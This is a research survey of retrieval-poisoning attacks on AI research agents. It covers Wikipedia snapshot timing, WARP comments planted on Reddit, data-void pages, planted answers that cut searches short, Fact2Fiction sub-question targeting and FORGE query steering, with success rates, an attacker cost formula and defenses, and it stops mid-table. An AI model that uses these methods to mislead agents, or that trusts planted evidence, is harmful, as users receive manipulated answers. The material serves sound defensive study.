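# Predictable Information-Gathering by AI Agents as a Security Weakness

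## How AI agents gather information and why being predictable matters

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps to complete a task. Many agents search the web, open pages, fetch software, consult databases and call other software tools before they answer or act. Much of this material comes from people the agent's operator has never vetted, and members of the public can edit some of the pages that agents consult most. Predictability here means how well an outsider can foresee what an agent will consult. An outsider who can foresee where an agent will look can put misleading material there in advance, and needs no access to the agent, the model behind it or the user's account to do so.

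### One research task from question to report

Suppose a user asks an agent which home water filter best removes PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The agent first decides whether to search the web at all, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

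If it does search, the agent splits the question into sub-questions (which technologies remove PFAS, which products hold a certification, what they cost) and writes search queries for each. It chooses the wording, the number of queries, and whether to send them together or one after another. In conversations that 613 users of four chat platforms donated to the same study, the average ranged from 1.8 queries per prompt on Claude to 4.6 on Grok.

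The search engine then returns a list of results. The agent does not choose what is on the list, but its developer has usually chosen the engine and the list's length. ChatGPT's searches, for example, returned about 14 addresses per query, and DeepSeek's about five. The agent chooses which of these pages to open, although some systems skip that step and work from the short snippets under each result. After reading, it can follow up, try a different angle, look further into one source, or stop. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of attacks and defenses, that because of this loop, the text an agent retrieves shapes what it plans to look for next.

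Finally, the agent writes its report and chooses which pages to cite, but the citations are a poor record of what it consulted. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited 13 percent of the URLs its searches returned, and that on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims rested on pages that were returned by the search but not cited in the answer. A defender therefore needs the retrieval logs to know what reached an agent.

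### Deterministic and random policies

An agent's information-gathering policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it looks up, where, when and in what order. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) defines this policy formally. At step *t*, the agent draws an action *a_t* from a distribution π(· | *q*, *b_t*), where *q* is the user's question and *b_t* is the record of what it has established so far. The action is either a search query or the decision to stop, so the stopping rule is part of the policy.

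A policy is deterministic if the same question and the same findings always lead to the same next step. A written rule such as "check the manufacturer's manual, then open the top three results" is nearly deterministic. A policy is random if the next step can differ between runs even when the question and findings are the same. Most agents built on language models are random to some degree, even if nobody intended it. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Zhai and colleagues note that even a temperature of zero doesn't make a model repeatable when a provider hosts it and other programs call it over the network, because the output also depends on how the provider's servers batch requests. Search engines add further variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research model, reports noticeably different results for the same query sent twice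 in quick succession, and larger differences after a week.

This accidental variation may do little for security. Suppose an agent words its query in fifty equally likely ways, and forty-five of them bring up the same forum thread. An outsider has only a 2 percent chance of guessing the wording but a 90 percent chance of guessing the page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found this pattern in three open-source research agents running GPT-4o-mini, whose varied queries kept bringing up the same editable pages.

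Agents are not always this predictable. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) ran one open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times through Google's April 2026 deep research preview. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of web addresses that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. The median was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses between reports that typically cited 79 each. The people, companies and countries named in the reports overlapped more, at 0.12. On that prompt, an attacker who prepared a single page would probably have missed most runs.

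Zhai and colleagues found that sources varied less between runs. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 ten times on each of 20 questions with checkable answers. On a scale where 0 means that every run agreed, cited sources scored 0.44 on average and the findings drawn from them scored 0.76. Their search service was designed to return the same results for the same query, which the live web does not do. The two studies used different models, questions and search engines, so we cannot tell from them which of these makes an agent's reading vary. The Google figures also count only the exact addresses that the reports cited, and pages that the system read without citing may have overlapped more. A defender has to measure the specific agent on the questions it actually receives.

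Another drawback of accidental randomness is that nobody knows its probabilities, and an update to the model or the search engine can change them without notice. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a random choice made with stated probabilities. Suppose a defender vets four databases and has the agent pick one at random for each run, with equal probability. An attacker who has corrupted one database reaches the agent in a quarter of runs, and knowing the probabilities does not help the attacker predict which database the agent will pick. The right probabilities are seldom equal, and a later section calculates them with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds.

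### What an attacker plants and what the attacker has to foresee

Pre-positioned evidence is content that an attacker places in advance where an agent is likely to look. It is meant to make the model believe something, whereas a prompt injection is text in retrieved material written as an instruction to the model. A fabricated laboratory result for a water filter, for example, contains no instruction, so software that scans pages for instructions has nothing to detect. Luo and colleagues tested a case of this kind in 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox. The planted pages contained no instructions and only introduced an invented criterion for comparing products, and injection detection failed to stop them.

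The easiest place to plant such material is often user-generated content, such as forum threads and wikis. Luo and colleagues treat publishing a new website and adding a comment as separate levels of capability, because an attacker has to get a new website ranked but can add a comment to a thread that already ranks well.

Foresight can take several forms, and an attacker rarely needs all of them.

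- Topic. The attacker need not know any user's exact question, only that many people will ask about water filters. An agent with a narrow job, such as screening suppliers for one company, gives away more.
- Source. Search results cluster on a few sites, and the sites depend on the platform. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ten domains supplied 21 percent of all results on ChatGPT and 32 percent on Grok. Reddit and YouTube led on both and were absent from Claude's results.
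- Timing. An agent that compiles a briefing every Monday morning keeps a timetable that outsiders may learn.
- Order. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to one search service in the second half of 2025 (the logs do not record which models sent them). On average, 54 percent of the new words in a later query had already appeared in text the agent had retrieved. Whoever writes an early page may therefore influence the later searches. Agents also repeat themselves: *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes them alternating between substantially new queries and resubmissions of old ones.
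- Names of resources. Models sometimes produce addresses or software names that do not exist. Amani and colleagues put invented addresses at 1 to 2 percent of citations. An invented name is useful to an attacker if the model produces it repeatedly and nobody has registered it.
- Stopping rule. Ning and colleagues found that most clients requested a fixed number of documents per query, and that over 90 percent of sessions with more than one query ended within ten steps. If an agent reads five results and stops, an attacker has to get into those five, and a correction in sixth place never reaches the agent.

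### The Wikipedia snapshots

The best-documented attack built on timing concerns the collection of training data, before research agents were in wide use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how someone could make sure that a false edit to Wikipedia ended up in the data used to train language models. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit at a random moment has little chance of being included. But Wikipedia forbade crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers trained on regularly scheduled snapshots of the whole encyclopedia.

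For English Wikipedia a snapshot began on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software sorted articles by their identification number, divided them into blocks and gave each block to a worker process, which copied its articles in sequence. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time live. The pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so an article that a worker had reached nine hours after the start last time would come up about nine hours after the start this time:

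predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

Wikimedia did not publish the time at which it copied each article, so the researchers reconstructed it from the public timestamps of edits. Wikimedia must have copied an article after the last edit that the snapshot contains and before the first edit that it lacks, a window that often spans days. Because a worker moves through its block in order, an edit included in an earlier article sets a lower limit for every article after it, and an edit missing from a later article sets an upper limit for every article before it. These limits narrowed the windows sharply, and a straight line fitted through them gave a copying time for each article, with an error of at most 27 minutes on average. Most forecasts of copying times for the next snapshot fell within about 30 minutes of the times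 the researchers later reconstructed.

An attacker with that forecast has to time each edit carefully, because a late edit misses the snapshot and an early one gives volunteers time to remove it. About 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour, which left a usable gap. Carlini and colleagues calculated the chance that an edit would land before an article was copied and survive until then, and chose the lead time that maximized the average across all articles. At that lead time, an attacker could expect edits to reach the snapshot in 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent, largely because smaller encyclopedias are copied faster and at a steadier pace. Reverting an edit after the copy does not help, since it changes the live article but not the published snapshot.

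The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledged that limits on editing speed and bans on network addresses would keep a real attacker below 6.5 percent. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise the rate. Earlier work had poisoned models with about 0.01 percent of the training data, so even a much smaller success rate would have been enough.

They proposed two defenses. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a false edit would be live for roughly a tenth of that period, and about 90 percent of targeted articles would be copied without it. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold back the finished snapshot and apply trusted editors' reversions before releasing it. Extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50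 to 90 percent. Random ordering keeps the attacker from predicting when an article will be copied, while the delay works even if the attacker knows the exact schedule. Both defenses are weaker when volunteers rarely check an article or the false edit looks plausible, and an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring a deleted edit.

Wikimedia has since moved its export of article text to a new data pipeline to guarantee service levels, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in its public task tracker. In January 2026 it decided to publish the new exports, end the mid-month run and mark the older text dumps as deprecated, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new files come with checksums, which let a downloader confirm that a file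 arrived intact but cannot reveal a false edit that was in the article when the export ran. The older article export job stays in service, so it may still follow a timetable like the one from 2023, but once a month. None of these changes introduces the random order or the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues had proposed.

Developers can now also avoid the snapshots by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which supplies the latest version of any article on demand and a live stream of every change. A client that follows the stream receives false edits, but it also receives the reversions when editors make them. An agent that reads an article once and acts on it is worse off, because it never receives the correction.

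### What the attacker pays and gains

An attacker spends money or effort once to plant material, which can then affect every later run that looks in the same place. The same 2023 study estimated the cost of a different attack that didn't depend on timing. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired. For under $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01 percent of the images in a dataset. The researchers bought some of them, served nothing harmful, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

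For an agent the calculation has five terms. Let *C* be the cost of planting the material and keeping it up, *N* the number of runs on the topic while it stands, *e* the share of those runs that retrieve it, *s* the share of retrieving runs in which it changes the answer, and *v* what a changed answer is worth to the attacker. The attack pays when

*N* × *e* × *s* × *v* > *C*

In a hypothetical attack that costs $200, agents make 10,000 runs (*N*) and retrieve the attacker's content in half of them. The content changes the answer in 30 percent of those cases (*s*), and each changed answer earns the attacker $1, for a total of $1,500. If the defender makes the agent's reading less predictable and retrieval falls from 50 to 5 percent, the same attack earns $150, which is less than it cost. Removing the content sooner lowers *N*, and checking evidence better lowers *s*. *N* is higher when agents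 share a search engine, since one edit can affect several products at once.

The terms are multiplied, so a large *v* can make up for a small *e*. A seller of dubious supplements needs thousands of changed answers, while someone trying to mislead one bank's agent about one transaction needs to succeed only once. That person may find a 5 percent chance well worth $200.

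## Planting evidence on pages that agents keep returning to

The calculation above depends on how often agents retrieve planted material (*e*) and how often it then changes the answer (*s*). Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured both in 2026 for an attack they call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). Their simulated attacker adds a short recommendation for an invented product or business to a page that anyone can edit, and succeeds if the agent's report names that product or business. The attacker does not know which queries the agent will send.

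### Varied searches, recurring pages

The 176 test questions fell into 11 topic clusters, such as canceling Xfinity internet service, choosing antivirus software, finding brunch in Detroit and buying cryptocurrency. Each cluster started from one to three typical search phrases, and GPT-5.1 reworded each phrase ten times. The researchers put every question to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source research systems. All three used Google results and ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

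STORM searches by simulating research conversations from three perspectives, Co-STORM by staging a discussion among several agents, and OmniThink by building a tree of subtopics. On average, STORM retrieved 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of these pages, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

Despite these differences, each system kept retrieving the same editable pages. In all 11 clusters, STORM retrieved at least one editable page for two or more questions. Co-STORM and OmniThink each did so in 10 clusters. STORM had 163 of these recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink read the least, yet it retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single edit to one of them could reach both systems.

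Most questions in a cluster are rewordings of each other, so some recurrence is unsurprising. We can infer little from this result about people who ask different questions about the same subject, a case the researchers tested later with questions about supplements.

### From the page to the report

To avoid putting false claims on the live web, Zhang and colleagues placed a program between each system and its search service. If a targeted page appeared in the results, the program added the planted text before the system read them. Otherwise it did nothing, so the simulated attacker could not force a system to retrieve the page. In the main test, the systems saw only the search engine's snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks simple page requests. The planted text was about 13 words long.

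With one targeted page per cluster, the results were:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text reached the system (exposure) | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the targeted page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the attacker's content in 38 to 51 percent of reports. That range matches the last row of the table, which gives the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the page came up. Across all runs, 22 to 37 percent of reports named the product.

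No report named the product unless the system had retrieved the targeted page. The overall mention rate is therefore the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs, which for Co-STORM is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. This is clearly true of citations on Co-STORM, which cited the page every time it retrieved it. It is less clear for mentions, because about half of the exposed reports on Co-STORM and STORM, and more on OmniThink, left the product out. But exposure varied far more from topic to topic, and an attacker can raise it by targeting more pages. With three targeted pages per cluster, exposure rose to between 66 and 88 percent and mentions to between 33 and 46 percent.

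The results also depended on how each system handles what it retrieves. Co-STORM puts every snippet into its knowledge base. OmniThink passes on only the three passages most similar to each section of the report, and it named the product least often. In a separate test, the systems received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. Those words made up at most 4 percent of everything retrieved, but 30 to 53 percent of exposed reports still named the product.

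The planted text almost never reached the systems on questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, because searches rarely returned the same editable page twice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sites such as those of health authorities dominate the results. On cryptocurrency questions, the systems retrieved the planted text but named the invented coin in only 30 percent of exposed runs on Co-STORM, 22 percent on OmniThink and none on STORM. They named an invented roadside assistance company in 67, 45 and 100 percent of exposed runs, respectively. The researchers conjecture that a new towing service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown coin makes the model more skeptical. Each percentage is based on at most 22 runs, and often on fewer than a dozen.

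The set-up helped the attacker in three ways. The researchers picked the targeted pages from logs of each system's own searches, whereas an outsider would have only ordinary search results. The model that wrote the planted text was given four-fifths of the questions in the cluster. In the snippet test, the planted text always appeared in the snippet, although a real search engine might show other parts of a long thread. The set-up also hindered the attacker by always placing the planted text last, where a system that shortens its input is most likely to cut it. The researchers did not measure how long such comments survive moderation or how long the same pages keep ranking in search results.

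Their supplement test used more varied questions. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about peptides and other compounds with little evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Exposure was 21.5 percent, about a third of its level in the main test. Among exposed runs, 46.5 percent of reports named the compound, close to the earlier 50.6 percent. Overall, one report in ten recommended or mentioned it. Nearly all of the drop came from lower exposure, so a defender needs a realistic range of questions to estimate the risk to a particular agent.

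### What the commercial agents' citations reveal

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini-deep-research) or Gemini Deep Research (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025). Both search on their developers' own servers, so a test would have required planting false claims on the live web. Instead, they asked both systems the same 176 questions and examined the citations.

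User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1 percent), compared with 3 of 748 for OpenAI's agent. In every cluster, Gemini cited at least one such page for several questions, and it cited one video about canceling Xfinity 19 times.

Gemini's reading is predictable enough to give an attacker a target, though the figures don't show that it would repeat a planted recommendation. OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret because its agent may rarely retrieve such pages, discard them after reading, or use them without citing them. Since agents on several platforms draw on pages they do not cite, three citations are weak evidence that the agent is safe.

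### Blocking, screening and comparing reports

The simplest defense is to refuse user-generated content. The researchers blocked eight sites on Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions again. This keeps out any text planted on those sites. The number of pages per question also fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because Co-STORM did not search again to replace the blocked pages. An automated grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

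Those losses look small, but Zhang and colleagues think their metrics understate them. The grader mostly rewards how well the language model writes, and the variety measure does not fully capture what first-hand accounts add. A user who asks where to eat brunch may lose the most useful sources without any change in the score. A list of blocked sites is also never complete. For example, some clean reports about canceling Xfinity cited the company's own customer forum, which was not among the eight blocked sites.

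Screening each page for suspicious text avoids that loss in principle. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used computer-optimized strings of words that read like gibberish. A common filter therefore measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and discards pages that score too high. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The snippets with planted text had lower perplexity, because a language model had written the added text in smoother prose than ordinary Reddit users write. A standard filter would have discarded real comments and kept the planted ones.

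Reversing the filter would not help much. Given one planted snippet and one ordinary one, the best of three detectors would pick the planted one about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing. The researchers also estimated that having a language model judge the snippets would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls if it checked only user-generated pages, and 33 to 61 percent if it checked everything. They did not test how accurate such a judge would be.

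Finally, a defender could inspect the finished report. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, successfully attacked reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions in the same cluster scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Part of that gap comes from comparing different questions, so two clean runs of the same question would have been a stricter baseline. Still, one added recommendation changes little of a long report, so a check on the report's overall style or meaning is unlikely to catch the addition.

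### Filling a topic where nothing else exists

An attacker can also avoid popular pages and choose a subject on which almost nothing has been written, which researchers call a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on the live web with 56 invented claims designed to be harmless, including a reason why small aircraft at an air show are painted red and a new term for office areas without sensors. They published one page for each claim and took the pages down after the experiment.

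Twenty-five days after publication, they asked three commercial products about every claim: ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Each product got a neutral, an excited and a skeptical version of the question, which made 504 answers in all. The attack counted as a success if the answer used the page's content, cited the page or listed it among the sources. By that standard it succeeded in 156 answers, or 31 percent, and the result depended heavily on where the page was hosted:

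| Hosting of the planted page | Topics | Successful answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, indexed automatically | 20 | 101 of 180 | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 55 of 189 | 29% |
| New site, left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0 of 135 | 0% |

The old domain also had other pages and incoming links, so the experiment cannot show which of its features mattered. Each hosting level was tested on different topics, and some topics were much easier to exploit than others. The attack's success rate against Gemini fell from 78 percent for the old domain to 14 percent for new sites submitted by hand, while its rate against ChatGPT was about 40 percent for both. The zero in the last row is easier to interpret, because a page cannot mislead anyone if search engines have not found it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues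 (2026) found the same obstacle in fixed document collections, where malicious text that had not been optimized for retrieval never came up for natural queries.

How the page was written mattered less. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 pages the features that marketers recommend for attracting AI citations, such as statistics, an early summary and links to sources, and left them out of the other ten. The features had no significant effect, and the study could rule out a doubling of the odds of success. The topic did matter. Attempts succeeded most often when the claim was attached to a recent event and least often when the question presupposed a conspiracy, perhaps because loaded wording makes the products more cautious.

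Of the 149 answers that cited the planted page or used its content, 40 (27 percent) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, or 22 percent of all 504 answers, passed on the planted material without either. Warnings or doubts appeared in 41 percent of the affected answers to skeptical questions and 16 percent of those to neutral ones, but asking skeptically did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answer. Before publishing anything, the researchers had asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics, and it had denied the claim in 17 cases.

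### Editing an established page or filling an empty topic

A comment on a popular thread can reach anyone who asks an ordinary question about brunch or antivirus software, but a page in a data void reaches only people who already use the attacker's term or ask about the attacker's claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had prompted these people to do so, for instance by praising an unknown supplement in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. When the researchers added more of the planted page's vocabulary to the neutral questions, the success rate rose from 29–32 percent to 38–39 percent. An attacker who wants to mislead one organization may find it easy to prompt such questions, since a supplier can put an unfamiliar product name in its own sales material.

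The obstacles also differ. A comment on an established thread mainly has to get past moderators. A new page has no moderator, but it needs a host that search engines treat as reputable, and old domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones.

When an agent retrieves an edited thread, the false recommendation appears among real ones, and the agent's report usually lists the invented restaurant beside restaurants that exist. In a data void, the planted page may be the only evidence on the subject, leaving the agent nothing to compare it with.

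Blocking user-generated content therefore stops the edited thread but does little against an ordinary website in a data void. Checking whether independent sources agree is more useful there, provided the agent treats a lack of other sources as a reason for doubt and tells the user. An agent that finds no other sources and searches more widely may only find the planted page again through other queries.

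The similar headline rates, 22 to 37 percent for WARP and 31 percent for data voids, do not show that the two attacks are equally effective. The WARP study tested systems running a small, old model and counted reports that named an invented product. The data-void experiment tested newer commercial products and also counted answers that cited the page to cast doubt on it. Guerra and colleagues say a fair comparison would have to hold the topic as constant as possible, which neither study was designed to do.

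### Planted answers that end the search

Planted pages can shorten an agent's search, which might otherwise have turned up evidence against them. In March 2026, Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reported tests of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 hard questions that take several searches to answer. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer that another model had already given and generated a document supporting it.

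The Salesforce researchers first inserted the document directly into the agent's search results. About 80 percent of final answers then matched the planted one exactly, and accuracy fell from just over 20 percent to nearly zero. The results were similar whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents also searched less than they did without the document. According to Salesforce, they stopped looking for the answer and tried to confirm the one they had, then often gave it even when they found no support. They also reported more confidence in their answers, so a defender should not rely on low stated confidence to reveal an attack.

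Next, the researchers mixed the planted documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and let the agent search it. The 120B model gave the planted answer to 22.9 percent of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 percent. If the documents were as persuasive here as when the researchers inserted them directly, the agent must have found one for only about 29 percent of questions (0.229 / 0.80). Like the Cornell results, this rough estimate suggests that retrieval is a large obstacle, even for an attacker who knows the exact question. A less specific attack, using three documents per question that each supported one fact taken from it, succeeded almost as often, at 18.5 percent.

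The test used simple keyword search on a collection far smaller than the web, so these rates may not carry over to a commercial search engine. The drop in searching probably generalizes better, because it concerns what the agent does after reading the page.

### Cases from 2026

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain gave the clearest public demonstration of a data void. He published a page on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating its claims, he said in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that the topic was easy to capture because almost nobody had searched for it.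 Germain's account, republished as Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, says that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke.

A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own article, but failed. Germain told Scientific American that she probably failed because many other pages already repeated his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, the first page to fill a void gains an advantage, which a public correction may even strengthen. He also described commercial cases, including product reviews based on a fake study that a company had put online.

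Companies have used the other route on Reddit. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a large forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said sellers were planting posts for AI search engines to pick up. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), the moderators moved these subjects into weekly group threads. The OECD's public database of AI incidents lists the case as *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026).

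One moderator gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a health app. Once the thread had comments, the user edited the original post to add a link to the app. The moderator suspected that the app's makers were behind the post and believed that bots had written some of the comments. If so, they waited until the page was established before adding the promotion, so a check at the time of posting would have missed it.

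These reports show that companies are trying to change chatbots' answers by planting posts. Nobody compared answers with and without the posts, so it is unclear how often they changed an answer.

Reddit removes a great deal of such material. It says it detects about 25,000 new bot posts and comments a day, according to InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026). It also removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20 percent, MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported. These figures do not measure how many planted comments remain or how long they stay up. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that moderators can hardly distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one by its text, and cannot ban restaurant recommendations.

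## Anticipating an agent's sub-questions and mistaken names

The attackers in the previous section could ignore an agent's queries because the same forum pages kept coming up. An attacker can also predict an agent's sub-questions by giving a likely task to a similar model, and then prepare evidence for each one. Other options are to plant a term that the agent will look up, or to register a name that models repeatedly invent.

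### Copying a fact-checker's plan

Automated fact-checkers split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each, and combine the answers into a verdict with a written explanation. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, built an attack that copies this procedure. The attacker first submits the claim to the fact-checker and saves the explanation. The attack software then works in four steps:

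1. It splits the claim into as many as ten sub-questions.
2. It chooses a false answer to each one that contradicts the fact-checker's reasoning but not the other false answers.
3. It estimates how much the explanation relied on each sub-question and divides the planted documents in proportion.
4. It guesses up to five search queries per sub-question and uses their wording in the planted text, which makes retrieval more likely.

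The researchers tested two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, and a simpler system that searches only for the claim as a whole. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. The claims came from a benchmark annotated by professional fact-checkers, with an average of about 823 genuine documents per claim. For each system, the researchers kept the 265 to 274 claims it had judged correctly, then planted texts of up to 30 words, numbering 1 to 8 percent of the genuine documents. An attack succeeded if it turned a "supported" verdict into "refuted" or the reverse.

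| Planted material | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% | Whole-claim search, 1% | Whole-claim search, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim, or a bare denial of a true one | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
| An instruction to give the wrong verdict | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| False evidence on the main claim | 24.5% | 42.4% | 31.8% | 43.4% | 25.7% | 56.6% |
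| The same, with the claim's wording added (PoisonedRAG) | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 57.4% |
| False evidence on each sub-question (Fact2Fiction) | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 65.7% |

One of the researchers' examples shows why planted evidence about the main claim did worse. The false claim was that the actor Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, produced a text in which his friends confirmed the letter. But the fact-checker also asked what kind of source had first published the story. The planted text was irrelevant to that question, and the fact-checker found genuine evidence that the story came from a satirical website. Evidence about the main claim is less likely to appear in such narrow searches, and the answer to any sub-question it doesn't cover can show that the claim is false.

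Retrieval explains only part of the difference in success rates. In the DEFAME test with fewer planted texts, each attack supplied about 65 percent of the retrieved evidence, but Fact2Fiction, whose texts answered the questions the fact-checker was asking, succeeded 9 percentage points more often.

The fact-checker's published explanation helped the attacker most when the attacker could plant only a few documents. When the software instead divided the planted documents evenly among the sub-questions, the attack's success rate on InFact fell from 46.0 to 33.6 percent at the 1 percent level, but by only 3 points at the 8 percent level. An operator could withhold explanations, but users would then lose their means of checking a verdict.

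Rewording the claim before checking it gave little protection. At the 1 percent level, the attack's success rate fell from 42.4 to 39.4 percent on DEFAME and from 46.0 to 39.4 percent on InFact. A filter that discards tight clusters of similar documents lowered it to about 26 percent on both systems. The filter worked even better against PoisonedRAG, whose texts are more alike because they all address the same claim.

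The attacker in these tests knew the exact claim and could add texts directly to the collection that the fact-checker searched. On the open web, the texts would first have to rank in search results. But the attacker did not need an exact copy of the fact-checker's plan. The attack worked about as well on DEFAME, which writes no fixed list of sub-questions and adjusts its searches as it reads, as it did on InFact.

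### Steering the agent's later questions

An attacker who gets a page into an agent's first search results may be able to influence its later searches instead of having to guess them. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that searches once before it writes its list of sub-questions. In one example, the user asked about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents argued that the mainstream approach had failed and that sonofusion, a fringe idea, was taking over. The agent added a sub-question about sonofusion, and searching for it returned more of the planted documents.

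The researchers wrote five documents for each of 25 questions. Each built on the conclusions of the earlier ones, so together they resembled independent studies that agreed. The documents had to outrank real search results to reach the agent. The agent used o4-mini for planning, GPT-4.1 for writing and GPT-4o-mini for searching.

To measure the damage, Pan and colleagues had a model extract 30 claims from each report and compare them with the claims in the planted documents. They weighted each claim by its type, from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a statement that frames the whole topic. The infection score is the share of the total weight that comes from matching claims. It averaged 26.4 percent over all 25 questions. On a subset of ten, their attack scored 38.5 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for PoisonedRAG and 18.8 percent for another earlier attack.

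Another experiment separated the effect of the sub-questions from that of the planted documents. The researchers saved the sub-questions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then repeated the research using each saved list, with either one or five planted documents that the search could return.

| Infection score | One planted document in the search pool | Five planted documents in the search pool |
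|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions saved from runs with one | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sub-questions saved from runs with five | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra documents made no difference with the first list, presumably because few of the agent's searches led to them. Changing the list raised the score even with only one document available.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to keep the sub-questions on course. Their defense, root-query anchoring, stores the user's original question and adds it to the model's prompt at two points: when the agent turns retrieved evidence into sub-questions, and when it summarizes what it has learned and proposes the next round. On the ten-question subset it performed better than three other defenses:

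| Defense | Infection score | Report quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Discarding text with high perplexity | 29.3% | 0.497 |
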